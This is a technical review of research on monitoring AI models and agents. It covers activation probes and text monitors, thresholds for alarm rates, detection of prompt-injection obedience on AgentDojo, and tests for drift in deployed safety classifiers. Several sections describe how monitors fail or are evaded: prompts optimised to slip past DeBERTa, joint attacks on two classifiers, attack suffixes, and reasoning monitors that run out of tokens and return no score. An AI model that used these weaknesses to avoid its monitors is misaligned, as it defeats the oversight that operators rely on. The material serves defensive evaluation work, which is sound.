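A probe that monitors a model's reasoning could stop a harmful answer before the model writes it. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) gave harmful requests to open reasoning models, cut off the reasoning after each sentence, and had the models write their final answers from there. They used a linear probe on the activations at the end of each sentence to predict whether the answer would be safe.

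Given the complete reasoning, the probe had F1 scores between 69 and 74 on three benchmarks, while GPT-4.1-nano, reading the text, scored between 51 and 55. F1 here combines the share of answers predicted safe that were safe with the share of safe answers found. Seven graduate students also did worse than the probe on a smaller test, and those who had studied labelled examples did worse than those who hadn't. The text can be misleading because a model may write that a request is illegal and then comply. But the probe's advantage was smaller on other models, and by another measure a text classifier beat it on two of them.

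Chan and colleagues then applied a probe trained on complete reasoning to partial reasoning. Its F1 score rose steadily, from about 50 before any reasoning to between 75 and 80 at the end. It did better than probes trained on partial reasoning, which suggests that models often settle early on whether to comply. But random guessing scored about 27 on this benchmark, so the probe got much of its information from the request alone. The training and test requests also came from the same benchmark, so the experiment tests the probe on unfamiliar positions in the reasoning more than on unfamiliar kinds of request.

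*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) describes a probe that updates its score at every token. At each layer, it processes the activations into a list of features and keeps the highest value of each feature so far:

$$u_t = \max_{1\le i\le t}\phi(h_i), \qquad s_t = w\cdot u_t + b.$$

The score can fall even though the features never decrease, because some of the weights in $w$ are negative. After the layers are combined, a second classifier takes the whole sequence of scores as input, so it can distinguish a brief spike from a lasting increase, unlike a monitor that keeps only the highest score.

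### Labels for an agent's internal states

Training a probe on an agent's individual steps requires a label for each step, but usually only the outcome of the whole task is known. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) uses a step-scoring model and conformal prediction to label the agent's internal state at each step as leading to success or failure. In two interactive environments, linear probes could separate the two kinds of state. Steering the agent's activations towards the success direction also improved its results.

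Labels with a conformal guarantee could provide training data for a probe without requiring people to label every step. But the guarantee covers only the labels, so a probe trained on them needs its own alarm threshold. The guarantee also requires exchangeable data, and steps from the same task are not exchangeable. Steering also changes the later states that the probe will read.

### Warning signals in a robot

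OpenVLA is an open model that turns camera images and written instructions directly into robot movements. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) tested whether its activations show that it is about to fail. They ran five simulated tasks 20 times each. Covering part of the camera image with a black rectangle cut the success rate from 57% to 17%. They trained a probe on these runs to recognise the last steps before a failure.

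Within failed runs where a black rectangle covered part of the camera image, the probe had an AUROC of 0.972. A comparison method, which measured how much the robot's chosen movement changed when the image changed slightly, did no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.496. When Mahato and Ren shifted the image instead, the same probe's AUROC fell to 0.689. The AUROC also varied irregularly by layer, with values of 0.952 at layer 8, 0.801 at layer 10 and 0.972 at layer 16.

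Even the 0.972 may be too high. The training and test runs used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so the probe may have relied on similarities to specific situations in its training data. It may also have relied on how far a task had progressed, since the steps before a failure tend to come late.

Mahato and Ren then set a threshold at the 95th percentile of step scores from runs with unaltered images. Warnings were active during only 2.6% of steps in these runs, but each run had an average of 3.32 separate warnings. Some of the warnings may have been justified, because the robot failed 43 of 100 runs with unaltered images in the main test. But they tested the threshold on the same runs they used to set it, so new runs could produce even more warnings.

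### What AUROC leaves out

Raising every score by the same amount doesn't change the AUROC, but it increases the false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold. Suppose the scores of safe and unsafe steps are each normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with means of 0 and 2 respectively. The AUROC is 0.92, about the same as for the probes for high-stakes conversations. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of safe steps. The table shows what happens if new data shift all the scores and the developer keeps this threshold. The last column assumes independent steps.

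| Change in all scores | AUROC | Safe steps flagged | Unsafe steps caught | Safe 20-step tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 1% | 37% | 18% |
| Up by 1 | 0.92 | 9% | 75% | 86% |
| Down by 1 | 0.92 | 0.04% | 9% | 0.9% |

AUROC on single inputs also doesn't measure how many safe tasks a monitor would interrupt, or when in a task it would raise an alarm. A monitor that detects a deletion only after the files are gone can have the same AUROC as one that detects the preparations for it.

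Recalibrating on safe tasks of the new kind would correct both shifts in the table, because the scores still rank steps as well as before. It would help the robot's probe much less on shifted camera images, where the ranking got worse. If scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.689 catches only about 5% of unsafe steps at a false-alarm rate of 1% per step, even with a perfectly calibrated threshold.

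## Audits of agent monitors with thresholds fixed in advance

Researchers who report a detection rate at 5% false alarms often choose the threshold using the test data. That threshold gives 5% false alarms by construction, so the result can't show whether a threshold set beforehand would have done the same. AUROC can't show this either, because it doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. In a stronger test, the researcher fixes the score, the threshold, and the unit for counting false alarms, such as a step or a whole task, before seeing the test data.

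Fixing the score in advance also stops researchers from trying many versions and reporting the best one. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of version can matter for MTK, a published jailbreak detector that compares each prompt's activations with those of 1,600 randomly chosen reference prompts. MTK's developers released one random seed for each of four language models. Among about 50 seeds per model, the released seed had the best average AUROC for three models and the second best for the fourth. Tehabsim and colleagues don't speculate about why.

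### Four settings and their units

Gao audited activation probes in four settings, two of them with agents.

| Setting | What the monitor predicts | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | Whether much is at stake in a conversation | One input |
| Refusals | Whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse, before it writes anything | One request |
| AgentDojo | Whether an agent will obey an instruction planted in a tool's output | One attack case, attempted ten times |
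| ST-WebAgentBench | Whether a browser agent will fail, before each action | One task template |

In each setting, Gao compared a probe with a monitor that reads the text available at the same moment, and with a combination of the two. The comparison shows whether a probe helps in practice. In principle, a perfect text monitor would make a probe unnecessary, because the model computes its activations from the same text.

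After training the monitors, Gao used separate safe units to set thresholds, with 95% confidence that the true false-alarm rate was at most 5% or 10%. For the agent tests, Gao fixed the monitors and thresholds, then ran the monitors once on the test cases. Gao also decided beforehand that a useful monitor had to catch at least 80% of unsafe units.

An AgentDojo case combines a user's task with a planted instruction. The agent, Qwen2.5-7B, attempted each case ten times with some randomness, and the monitor scored each attempt just after the planted text arrived. A case counts as a false alarm if the monitor flags any safe attempt, and as a detection if it flags any unsafe attempt. A case in which the agent resists the instruction seven times and obeys it three times therefore enters both calculations. Of the 82 test cases that reached the monitoring point, 75 had at least one safe attempt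 and 38 had at least one unsafe attempt.

### Results on AgentDojo

| Monitor | False alarms, 5% setting | Detections, 5% setting | False alarms, 10% setting | Detections, 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 2 of 75 | 2 of 38 | 15 of 75 | 22 of 38 |
| Probe, last token | 0 of 75 | 2 of 38 | 14 of 75 | 20 of 38 |
| Text and probe combined | 0 of 75 | 1 of 38 | 15 of 75 | 22 of 38 |
| Probe, average over tokens | 0 of 75 | 0 of 38 | 0 of 75 | 4 of 38 |

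The averaging probe had an AUROC of 0.922 on single attempts, yet it caught none of the 38 unsafe cases at the 5% setting. With so few cases, its true detection rate could be as high as about 9%, still far too low. With 100 calibration cases, the 5% setting puts the threshold at the second-highest score, so two safe cases with very high scores can push it above the scores of nearly all unsafe cases.

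The other three monitors caught more than half of the unsafe cases at the 10% setting, but their false-alarm rates were 18.7% and 20.0%. For the last-token probe, the 10% setting moved the threshold from the second-highest to the fifth-highest calibration score. This raised false alarms from 0 to 14 and detections from 2 to 20. Many test scores must lie in the narrow band between the two thresholds, so a small error in the threshold has a large effect.

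### Whether chance explains the false alarms

A calibration set can be unlucky, so a rate above 10% does not by itself show that the test cases were different. Suppose the 100 calibration cases and the 75 test cases were exchangeable. Their 175 highest safe scores would then be like a shuffled deck with 100 calibration cards and 75 test cards. The threshold is the fifth-highest calibration score. For 14 or more test scores to lie above it, at most four of the top 18 scores can come from calibration. On average, about ten would. The probability of four or fewer is

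$$\sum_{j=0}^{4}\frac{\binom{100}{j}\binom{75}{18-j}}{\binom{175}{18}} \approx 0.0017.$$

Gao gets the same number from a beta-binomial distribution and concludes that the calibration and test cases came from different distributions. The result could also arise because the two sets use different user tasks and cases built on the same task may get similar scores. The 175 cases would then contain fewer independent draws, and the probability of a result this extreme would be higher than 0.0017. In either case, the assumption behind the threshold failed, because the 95% confidence requires independent cases from one distribution.

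At the 5% setting, all detections and both of the text monitor's false alarms came from tasks that used the messaging tool Slack. The text monitor's false-alarm rate was 14% on those tasks and 2.7% overall.

The results depend heavily on the choice of ten attempts as the unit. Gao later repeated the analysis with a single attempt per case, recalibrating each time. At the 10% setting, the text monitor then caught from 5% to 94% of unsafe cases, depending on which of the ten attempts the analysis used. Using ten attempts per case stress-tests systems that retry, and doesn't represent an agent that runs each task once. An operator who stops a task at the first alarm would need another analysis, since the later attempts would never happen.

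The evidence is also narrow. Both agent tests use one layer of the same 7-billion-parameter model, and the AgentDojo test covers one kind of attack. The 38 unsafe cases are fewer than the 40 Gao required in advance, so Gao labels the test as having insufficient support. The test shows that these monitors failed as alarms here, but not how often probes fail in general.

### Too few safe tasks to set a threshold

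On ST-WebAgentBench, the agent worked in a browser with customer-management software. The probe had an AUROC of 0.874 and the text monitor 0.850, but Gao set no threshold for either because calibration had only 23 independent safe task templates. Limiting the false-alarm rate to 5% at 95% confidence requires 59 templates, and limiting it to 10% requires 29. The test produced no false alarms only because Gao had switched the alarms off, and Gao doesn't count this as a success.

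A developer would have had only 23 calibration scores for setting the threshold, although the test runs contained 2,237 scored browser actions. Even with the threshold at the highest of those scores, the developer could have claimed with 95% confidence only that the false-alarm rate was at most about 12%. The weaker guarantee, which holds on average over calibration sets, would have allowed a threshold for a 5% rate.

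### Two settings where probes helped

Adding a probe to the text monitor improved detection in both settings without an agent, as the detection rates below show.

| Setting | Text, 5% setting | Text and probe, 5% setting | Text, 10% setting | Text and probe, 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | 38% | 64% | 67% | 74% |
| Refusals | 61% | 72% | 74% | 78% |

Only the gain on high-stakes inputs at the 10% setting could plausibly be due to chance. The combined monitors also kept their false alarms within the limits, but none reached the required 80% detection rate. These two tests provide weaker evidence than the agent tests because Gao had seen earlier results on the same benchmarks. The text monitor for high-stakes inputs used only words and phrases, so a stronger one might have narrowed the gap. In the refusal data, 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the training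 data. Without them, the probe still added 8 percentage points at the 5% setting and 3 at the 10% setting.

The two settings fell short for different reasons. For high-stakes inputs, calibration had only 69 safe units, so the 5% threshold was the highest of their scores. Lowering it to the third-highest score raised detection from 64% to 74%, while false alarms rose only to 2.3%. Because that is still below 5%, more calibration data could have justified the lower threshold. Refusals had 372 calibration units, and moving between the two thresholds raised false alarms from 2.4% to 9.1% but detection by only six points. More calibration data would have helped little there because the scores of the two classes overlap so much.

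### Three failures and their remedies

| Failure | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Too few calibration units | No threshold qualifies, or false alarms stay far below the limit | Collect more independent safe tasks |
| Poor separation in the tail | A valid threshold misses many unsafe cases | Improve the score |
| Threshold does not carry over | False alarms on new data are far from the target | Recalibrate on data from the new setting |

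A developer who can't collect more tasks can accept a higher false-alarm limit or lower confidence.

Improving the score is harder. Gao retrained the refusal probe to focus on false-alarm rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. A developer who chose between the two versions by AUROC would have picked the one that did worse at that setting. However, this result was exploratory and came from test data that Gao had already seen. A similar version for the 5% setting cut detection from 72% to 57%.

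Adding examples of a missed attack can improve detection of that attack but reduce detection of others. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's reference prompts with examples of an attack that appends a special suffix to a harmful request. On Llama-3, detection of this attack rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of 11 other attacks fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, detection of the suffix attack fell, and average detection of the others fell from 47% to about 10%.

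Recalibration can bring false alarms back to the intended rate when a threshold doesn't carry over to new data, but it may reveal that the monitor separates harmful from harmless prompts poorly. In a test on single prompts rather than agent tasks, Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold for 5% false alarms on curated instructions. MTK then flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the language model. An equally small set of real prompts worked better for calibration, so the size of the set wasn't the cause. After recalibration on real prompts, false alarms were between 3.2% and 5.4%. But on Llama-2, average detection fell to 57% from 97%, a figure that had depended on flagging nearly a quarter of harmless prompts.

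A score that detects few attacks at a valid threshold may also detect many more at a slightly higher false-alarm rate. On Llama-2, MTK caught 11% of the suffix attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. A developer who saw only the first result might discard the score instead of raising the false-alarm limit.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) also tested whether agent monitors' thresholds carry over from one benchmark to another. Before running two monitors, the researchers registered the prediction that they would not, and this held for both. Another registered prediction, that the monitors would flag fewer unsuccessful attacks than a word-frequency classifier, could not be tested because the classifier flagged none at its transferred threshold.

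### How early the first alarm comes

A monitor can keep its false alarms within the limit and catch most failures, yet still raise the alarm too late to prevent them. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured when the first alarms came on four agent benchmarks. Their monitor predicts task failure, not harm. A language model first writes a program that sorts each step's record into fields, such as the tool and its result. A small neural network then turns the sequence of steps into a risk score. It learns to give high scores to steps in failed runs when at most three steps remain.

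To measure ranking, they used AUPRC, which is the share of alarms that are correct, averaged as the threshold falls and the monitor finds more of these final steps. A random monitor's AUPRC equals the share of steps that count as positive. They then chose thresholds on calibration runs so that at most 10% of successful runs would set off an alarm. In the table, an early alarm is one that comes more than three steps before the end.

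| Benchmark | AUPRC | Random AUPRC | Successful runs flagged | Failed runs flagged early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (web browsing) | 0.900 | 0.363 | 7.9% | 0.7% |
| τ²-Bench (dialogue with tools) | 0.696 | 0.089 | 8.9% | 19.2% |
| SkillsBench (coding) | 0.533 | 0.092 | 10.5% | 3.9% |
| TerminalBench (command line) | 0.557 | 0.070 | 10.1% | 17.8% |

The monitor's AUPRC was highest on WebArena, but its alarms were least useful there. It flagged only 28.7% of failed runs at any point, compared with over 95% on SkillsBench and TerminalBench. This is probably because only 7.9% of WebArena runs succeed, so most of the negative steps are early steps of failed runs. A monitor can get a high AUPRC by distinguishing early steps from late ones, but the alarm threshold depends on the highest scores in successful runs. The WebArena threshold is also based on little data. If calibration runs succeeded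 at the same rate as the rest, about 28 succeeded, just under the 29 needed for a 10% false-alarm rate at 95% confidence.

On SkillsBench, the monitor caught nearly all failures, but almost always within the last few steps. About 71% of failures there became apparent only when the benchmark's checker examined the result. Better training can't produce an early alarm if the record so far contains no sign of trouble. Huang and colleagues prove a limit of this kind. Let $r$ be the share of steps that are positive and $\pi$ the share of those that show any evidence of failure, while the rest look exactly like negative steps. With $h = 1-\pi$ for the share that shows none, and $c = 1-\pi r$, no monitor's AUPRC can exceed

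$$1 - h + \frac{r h^2}{c} - \frac{r(1-r)\,h(1-h)}{c^2}\,\ln(1-c).$$

For example, if 78% of positive steps on WebArena showed evidence of failure, the limit would be 0.90, the value the monitor reached. The limit depends on $r$, so AUPRC values from different benchmarks aren't directly comparable.

The thresholds stayed close to the 10% limit on test runs, unlike on AgentDojo. But calibration and test runs came from the same benchmark each time. TerminalBench has 34,397 runs of only 89 tasks, and Huang and colleagues appear to have divided it by run rather than by task, so the monitor may have benefited from having seen the same tasks in training, an advantage it would not have on new tasks.

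### Overconfidence at late steps

An agent's own estimate of success could serve as a simple monitor that raises an alarm when the estimate falls too low. Lin and colleagues asked four agents at every step how likely they were to complete the task. They measured whether these estimates matched the outcomes at different points in a run, but didn't set alarm thresholds. Two agents answered HotpotQA questions, which require several searches, in at most six steps. The other two did household tasks in the ALFWorld simulator in at most 50 steps. The table shows the average stated probability of success minus the actual success rate, in percentage points.

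| Agent and tasks | Early steps | Late steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | −10 | +29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | +25 | +61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | −12 | +42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | +30 | +83 |

All four agents were much more overconfident late in a run than early, though Gemini's late figure is based on only 13 steps. On ALFWorld, successful runs tend to finish early, so most of the runs that remain are failing. Qwen averaged 16 steps on the easiest kind of task and succeeded 97% of the time, while on the hardest it averaged 46 steps and succeeded 14% of the time. The agents did not reduce their estimates enough to account for the lower success rate of longer runs.

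Pooling all steps hid the overconfidence at late steps. Lin and colleagues grouped the estimates into ten ranges and averaged the gaps between stated and actual success. For Qwen on HotpotQA, correcting the estimates with a single formula for all steps reduced the average gap from 12.5 points to 2.8, but the late overconfidence hardly changed. They recommend reporting the gap separately for each part of a run, with its sign, because early underconfidence can cancel late overconfidence in a pooled figure.

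They also compared the stated estimates with a formula that used only the step number. On HotpotQA, Gemini's estimates ranked successful and failed runs better than the step number did, while for Qwen the difference was too small to be reliable. On ALFWorld, the step number ranked runs much better, with AUROCs of 0.755 against 0.533 for Qwen's estimates and 0.768 against 0.293 for Llama's. Llama's stated confidence was higher in runs that failed. Correcting its estimates brought the pooled calibration error almost to zero, but only by replacing them with nearly the same low probability at every step. The AUROC was then 0.498, no better than chance.

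ALFWorld also has a planner that detects when an action takes the agent further from its goal. In runs with at least one such error, the first came about a third of the way through for Qwen and a fifth of the way through for Llama. Each agent's stated confidence in that action averaged more than 84%. In about 60% of these runs, the agent later got back to where it had been before the error, but no more than 10% of the runs succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps spent undoing the error, so an alarm raised only once trouble is visible may leave too few steps to finish the task.

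## Detecting shift in live streams and deployed systems

A threshold that passes an audit can still fail months later, after users, tools or the agent's model have changed. By then the operator has a stream of new scores but usually few labels. Statistical tests can detect when the new scores no longer look like the calibration scores. That is a reason to check the threshold, but it doesn't show whether the monitor has become less accurate.

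### Comparing recent scores with old ones

The simplest test compares a sliding window of the latest scores, say the last 100, with a fixed set of reference scores from the time of calibration. Let $\hat F_{\text{ref}}(x)$ be the share of reference scores at or below $x$, and $\hat F_w(x)$ the same share among the last $w$ scores. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap between the two:

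$$D_w = \max_x \left|\hat F_w(x) - \hat F_{\text{ref}}(x)\right|.$$

If 90% of the reference scores are at most 0.2 but only 60% of the last 100 scores are, the statistic is at least 0.30. For an agent, the stream should contain one score per task, such as the task's highest, because step scores cluster within tasks and one long, unusual task could fill the window.

The usual significance levels for this test assume a single comparison, but an operator repeats the test after every task. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, therefore sets the alarm level by simulation. Leong runs the test on 50 simulated streams without a shift, records the highest value of $D_w$ in each, and uses the 97th percentile of these maxima as the alarm level. This limits false alarms only over streams of the simulated length, and the chance of a false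 alarm grows if the test runs for longer.

The test reacts quickly to a large, sudden change. Suppose the alarm level is 0.29 and every new score is higher than all the reference scores. Each new task then replaces a hundredth of the window, so the alarm comes after about 30 tasks. If only one task in ten is of the new kind, the statistic stays near 0.10 apart from random variation, and the alarm may never come.

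### Betting against exchangeability

Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, describe a test that an operator can check after every task for as long as the system runs. It converts each new score $s_n$ into a p-value that reflects its rank among all $n$ scores so far. In a version where high scores give low p-values,

$$p_n = \frac{\#\{i : s_i > s_n\} + \theta_n\,\#\{i : s_i = s_n\}}{n},$$

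where $\theta_n$ is a random number between 0 and 1. If the new score is the third highest of 100, its p-value lies between 0.02 and 0.03.

If the tasks are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The test bets that they aren't. Its evidence starts at 1, and each new p-value multiplies it by

$$1 + \epsilon\,(p_n - 0.5),$$

where $\epsilon = -1$ is a bet on low p-values, $\epsilon = 1$ a bet on high ones and $\epsilon = 0$ no bet. This factor averages 1 if the tasks are exchangeable, so Ville's inequality applies. An operator who raises an alarm when the evidence reaches 100 has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false one. The running product is a conformal test martingale. Vovk and colleagues divide the starting evidence equally among the three bets and reallocate 1% of it at each step, so the test doesn't need to know in advance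 which way the scores will move.

If every new score were the highest so far, a bet on low p-values would multiply the evidence by almost 1.5 each time and pass 100 after 12 tasks. Each bet may depend only on earlier p-values. As *Betting on Moments* (2026) explains, a martingale that could use the full data would have to stay constant under exchangeability, so it could never accumulate evidence.

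Vovk and colleagues tried the method on models trained to predict the quality of white wines, then switched the test data to red wines. With one of the models, the evidence rose to around $10^{70}$. When the score was the model's prediction error, the median delay before the evidence reached the alarm threshold of 100 ranged from 55 to 156 wines, depending on the model. The delay was shortest for the model whose accuracy fell most. Ignoring the sign of the error increased the range of median delays to 88–720 wines.

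In some runs the evidence eventually stopped growing because the test was ranking new wines against a history that now included the red wines. An operator who misses the first alarm period may therefore see the signal level off even though the threshold is still wrong.

The test also becomes slower during a long quiet period, because losing bets reduce the evidence. If the evidence has fallen to 0.001, a run of factors near 1.5 takes about 29 tasks to bring it to 100, compared with 12 from a starting value of 1. One remedy is to divide the current evidence by its lowest earlier value, which is a form of the cumulative sum used to combine step scores. Another is the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure, which adds up the ratios of the current evidence to each of its earlier values. Both give a weaker guarantee, which covers only the average wait for a false alarm. With an alarm level of 10,000, that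 wait is at least 10,000 tasks, or ten days for an agent that handles 1,000 tasks a day.

### Changed scores and changed accuracy

If attacks rise from 1% to 30% of tasks, the scores change a lot, but the monitor may catch the same share of attacks and flag the same share of safe tasks as before. Either test would probably raise an alarm. The alarm would be useful to a security team, but recalibrating in response would be a mistake.

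The opposite case is more dangerous. Suppose 1% of tasks are attacks, and attackers make all of them score like safe tasks. The monitor's detection rate collapses, but the share of tasks below any given score changes by at most one percentage point. Even with a perfectly known reference distribution, it takes a window of about 18,000 tasks for random variation in the KS statistic to shrink to that size.

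Leong found that a test on a classifier's scores can miss a shift even when attacks make up the whole stream. The test prompts were 22 attacks that the classifier, DeBERTa, had scored as safe. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on DeBERTa's scores missed the shift to these attacks in 38 of 40 runs. However, shortening the texts had removed the working part of the attack from four of the 22 prompts.

Labels would make it much easier to tell whether a shift has made predictions worse. In the wine experiment, a test based only on how far each wine's measurements lay from the training data raised an alarm after a median of 29 wines. Such a test can raise an alarm over new inputs even when predictions remain good. A test based on prediction errors doesn't raise an alarm if the model still predicts well on the new inputs, but it requires labels.

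*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) runs both kinds of test together. Its example is a hospital model that predicts sepsis from patients' records. If the patients become somewhat younger, the input test detects the change, and the method reweights the calibration data instead of raising an alarm. If they become much older than any patients in the training data, reweighting can't help and the second test raises an alarm. If a new microbe makes children sicker, the second test raises an alarm but the input test doesn't, so the relation between records and illness must have changed. For a safety monitor, the label corresponding to sepsis is whether a task was really unsafe, and the operator seldom has it in time.

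### Leong's tests on safety classifiers

Leong tested four classifiers. DeBERTa and Text-Moderation have 86 million parameters each, while the language models Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma have 8 billion and 9 billion. Each stream began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 prompts of a new kind. The four classifiers, five kinds of shift, two window sizes and 20 random orderings gave 800 combinations, or cells.

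A cell counted as a detection if the KS test raised its first alarm after the shift and raised none on a parallel stream with no shift. This happened in 694 cells, or 86.8%. The other 106 cells all had false alarms, either before the shift or on the parallel stream, and the test missed no shifts. With a window of 100, the average delay was 39.7 prompts. The table shows delays averaged over both window sizes for three of the shifts.

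| Classifier | Paraphrased harmful prompts | Harmful prompts in Singlish | Harmful prompts with an attack suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28 | 32 | 37 |
| Text-Moderation | 35 | 33 | 25 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 70 | 94 | 28 |
| ShieldGemma | 86 | 83 | 28 |

The two language models took more than twice as long as the small classifiers to react to paraphrases and Singlish, but not to attack suffixes. An operator therefore can't assume that an alarm level tested on one classifier will work as well on another.

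The 86.8% is weak evidence about lost accuracy, because Leong constructed the shifts. The reference prompts were all harmless and the new ones mostly harmful, so even a classifier that worked perfectly would have produced an alarm. The change was also sudden and complete. Another of the three shifts hid harmful passages in long texts, but the software cut off each text after 1,000 characters, which left only harmless text in 200 of the 300 examples.

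Ordinary traffic is harder to monitor. When Leong mixed harmless prompts from several sources, including code, creative writing and longer conversations, the KS test's false-alarm rate per stream rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on the mixture reduced it to 2.6%. Leong had already removed the harmless prompts that DeBERTa scored as unsafe, including 62% of the creative writing, so the false-alarm rate might be higher on unfiltered traffic.

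Slow contamination is also difficult to detect. In a simulation, the KS test detected the change in 80% of streams only when at least 20% of prompts were of the new kind. A cumulative sum needed only 4%, but took about 930 prompts to detect the change. Its false alarm rate on mixed harmless traffic is uncertain, because two runs of nominally the same experiment gave about 7% and 100%.

Leong also tried a betting test that compares the average score with its reference value. When both tests used 500 reference scores, the KS test was faster in eight of twelve combinations of classifier and shift, with an average delay of 27.5 prompts against 35.7 for the betting test. The betting test had seemed better at detecting weak shifts in an earlier comparison, but there it used 500 reference scores and the KS test used only 100. For sudden shifts, the size of the reference set may matter more than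 the choice of test.

### When reweighting silently does nothing

After an alarm, an operator could reweight the old calibration examples by density ratios, as Tibshirani and colleagues proposed. Leong estimated these ratios with a simple model that distinguished old prompts from new ones using their embeddings, the numerical representations that a classifier computes. Leong limited the ratios to between 0.1 and 10 to avoid extreme weights.

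For three of the four classifiers, the model separated old examples from new traffic perfectly, so every old example received the minimum weight of 0.1. Equal weights have the same effect as no reweighting. The effective sample size was about 300 of 300, which normally indicates that little information has been lost, so an operator would have to inspect the weights themselves to notice the failure.

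The model can separate old prompts from new ones even without a real shift. Leong randomly split ordinary prompts into pretend "old" and "new" groups. Using Text-Moderation's embeddings, the model labelled 94% of its training examples correctly but did no better than chance on other prompts. With 768 numbers per prompt and only 500 prompts, it could fit accidental differences between the groups.

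Reducing the embeddings to 32 dimensions partly solved the problem. On a shift to public jailbreak prompts, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma, against a target of 90%. At 128 dimensions, the weights collapsed again for both. Leong measured this recovery on only one kind of shift, in which the calibration examples were all harmless and the new ones all harmful. The labels therefore changed along with the inputs, which the theory behind the weights doesn't cover. Reducing the dimensions can improve coverage in practice, but it doesn't restore the guarantee.

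### A second monitor and missing scores

Attacks that leave one monitor's scores looking normal may still affect another's. Leong optimised 100 harmful prompts to evade DeBERTa, and 49 received safe scores. An alarm for unusually large disagreement between DeBERTa and Llama Guard flagged 37 of the 49, and comparing DeBERTa with Text-Moderation flagged 46. Random suffixes of the same length set off the Llama Guard alarm in only 6 of 49 cases.

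This protection is weaker against an attacker who has both models. In a separate test on two closely related classifiers, joint optimisation evaded both on 6 of the 13 prompts that both had originally scored as unsafe. A general-purpose model that attackers can't inspect may be harder to evade. GPT-4o-mini flagged 41 of the 49 prompts that evaded DeBERTa and wrongly flagged 7 of 1,000 harmless ones.

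A monitor can also stop producing real scores. Leong asked three reasoning models to rate prompts with a limit of 16 tokens, including their hidden reasoning. Each model used up the limit before answering and returned no valid scores for its 100 prompts. If software replaces an empty answer with a default score, the result is a stream of false alarms or, if the default is "safe", no alarms at all. OpenAI's o3 needed a limit of about 46 tokens to answer half of the simple harmless prompts, but 117 to answer half of the harmful prompts with attack suffixes. With a limit of 80, it answered nearly all of the harmless prompts and about 13% of the harmful ones. An operator who tested the limit only on harmless prompts would miss this failure. Counting missing scores separately is a simple precaution, and a sudden run of identical scores is worth investigating.

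### Betting on errors through model updates

Developers often replace models, tools and retrieval systems, and a test for any change in scores will react to many harmless updates. In *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, Dubey and Huo (2026) propose a test that reacts only to errors. Their system answers questions using retrieved documents and returns a set of possible answers, which counts as a miss if it doesn't contain the right answer.

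For each new version of the system, the operator collects fresh labelled questions, sets a threshold, and computes an upper limit on the miss rate that holds with high probability. They call this limit the allowance, $b$. After each question, the evidence changes according to

$$E_t = E_{t-1}\,\bigl(1 + \lambda\,(M_t - b)\bigr),$$

where $M_t$ is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. With an allowance of 17.5% and a bet of 2, each miss multiplies the evidence by 2.65 and each correct set multiplies it by 0.65. If the miss rate is exactly 17.5%, these factors average 1. If it rises to 40%, the evidence typically reaches 40 after about 28 questions, and an alarm at that level has at most a 2.5% chance of being false while the allowances are correct.

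The allowances may be wrong too, and the risk grows with each update. If each of 100 independent certificates has a 5% chance of being wrong, at least one is almost certainly wrong. Dubey and Huo therefore spread a single error budget across all versions, including those the operator tests and discards. The operator must choose each version before collecting its calibration data. Evidence carries over between versions, so a run of errors that spans an update still counts.

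They replayed stored answers of Qwen2.5 models to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. All 210 sequences with harmful shifts set off an alarm within 5,000 questions, and none of the 222 sequences with harmless shifts or no shift did. In another test, they replaced a model with a weaker one. Calibrating the new model on its own fresh data kept the miss rate at 9.9%, under the 10% target, while calibrating it on the old model's scores let the rate rise to 16.4%. The alarm isn't designed to catch an error of this size, because 16.4% is still below the 17.5% allowance that comes from using 100 calibration questions.

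The method needs the right answer to every question it bets on. The operator may leave some questions unlabelled, but must choose which ones in advance. As with the adaptive threshold, a safety team could therefore apply the same bet much more easily to false alarms than to missed attacks.

Labels are much easier to get when the quantity being predicted is an agent's published rating. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty for Continuous Agent Evaluation* (Gao, Wang and Yu, ICML 2026) forecasts quality scores for 50 agents from 18 signals collected every hour. Its adaptive conformal intervals widened by 35% after new agent releases and then narrowed again. The intervals adjust to forecast errors, which become known when the next scores arrive, so the result doesn't carry over directly to rare unsafe actions. It does suggest that releases are a natural time to recalibrate, and operators know their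 own release dates without waiting for a statistical test.

### Incidents and reviews from real systems

There is little evidence on how monitors perform after deployment. Google has deployed probes in Gemini to detect cyberattack requests, for example, but the detailed error rates come from prepared test sets. Recent public evidence from real systems consists mainly of incident reports and outside reviews, which show how monitoring can fail, but none measures how well a calibrated threshold held up over time.

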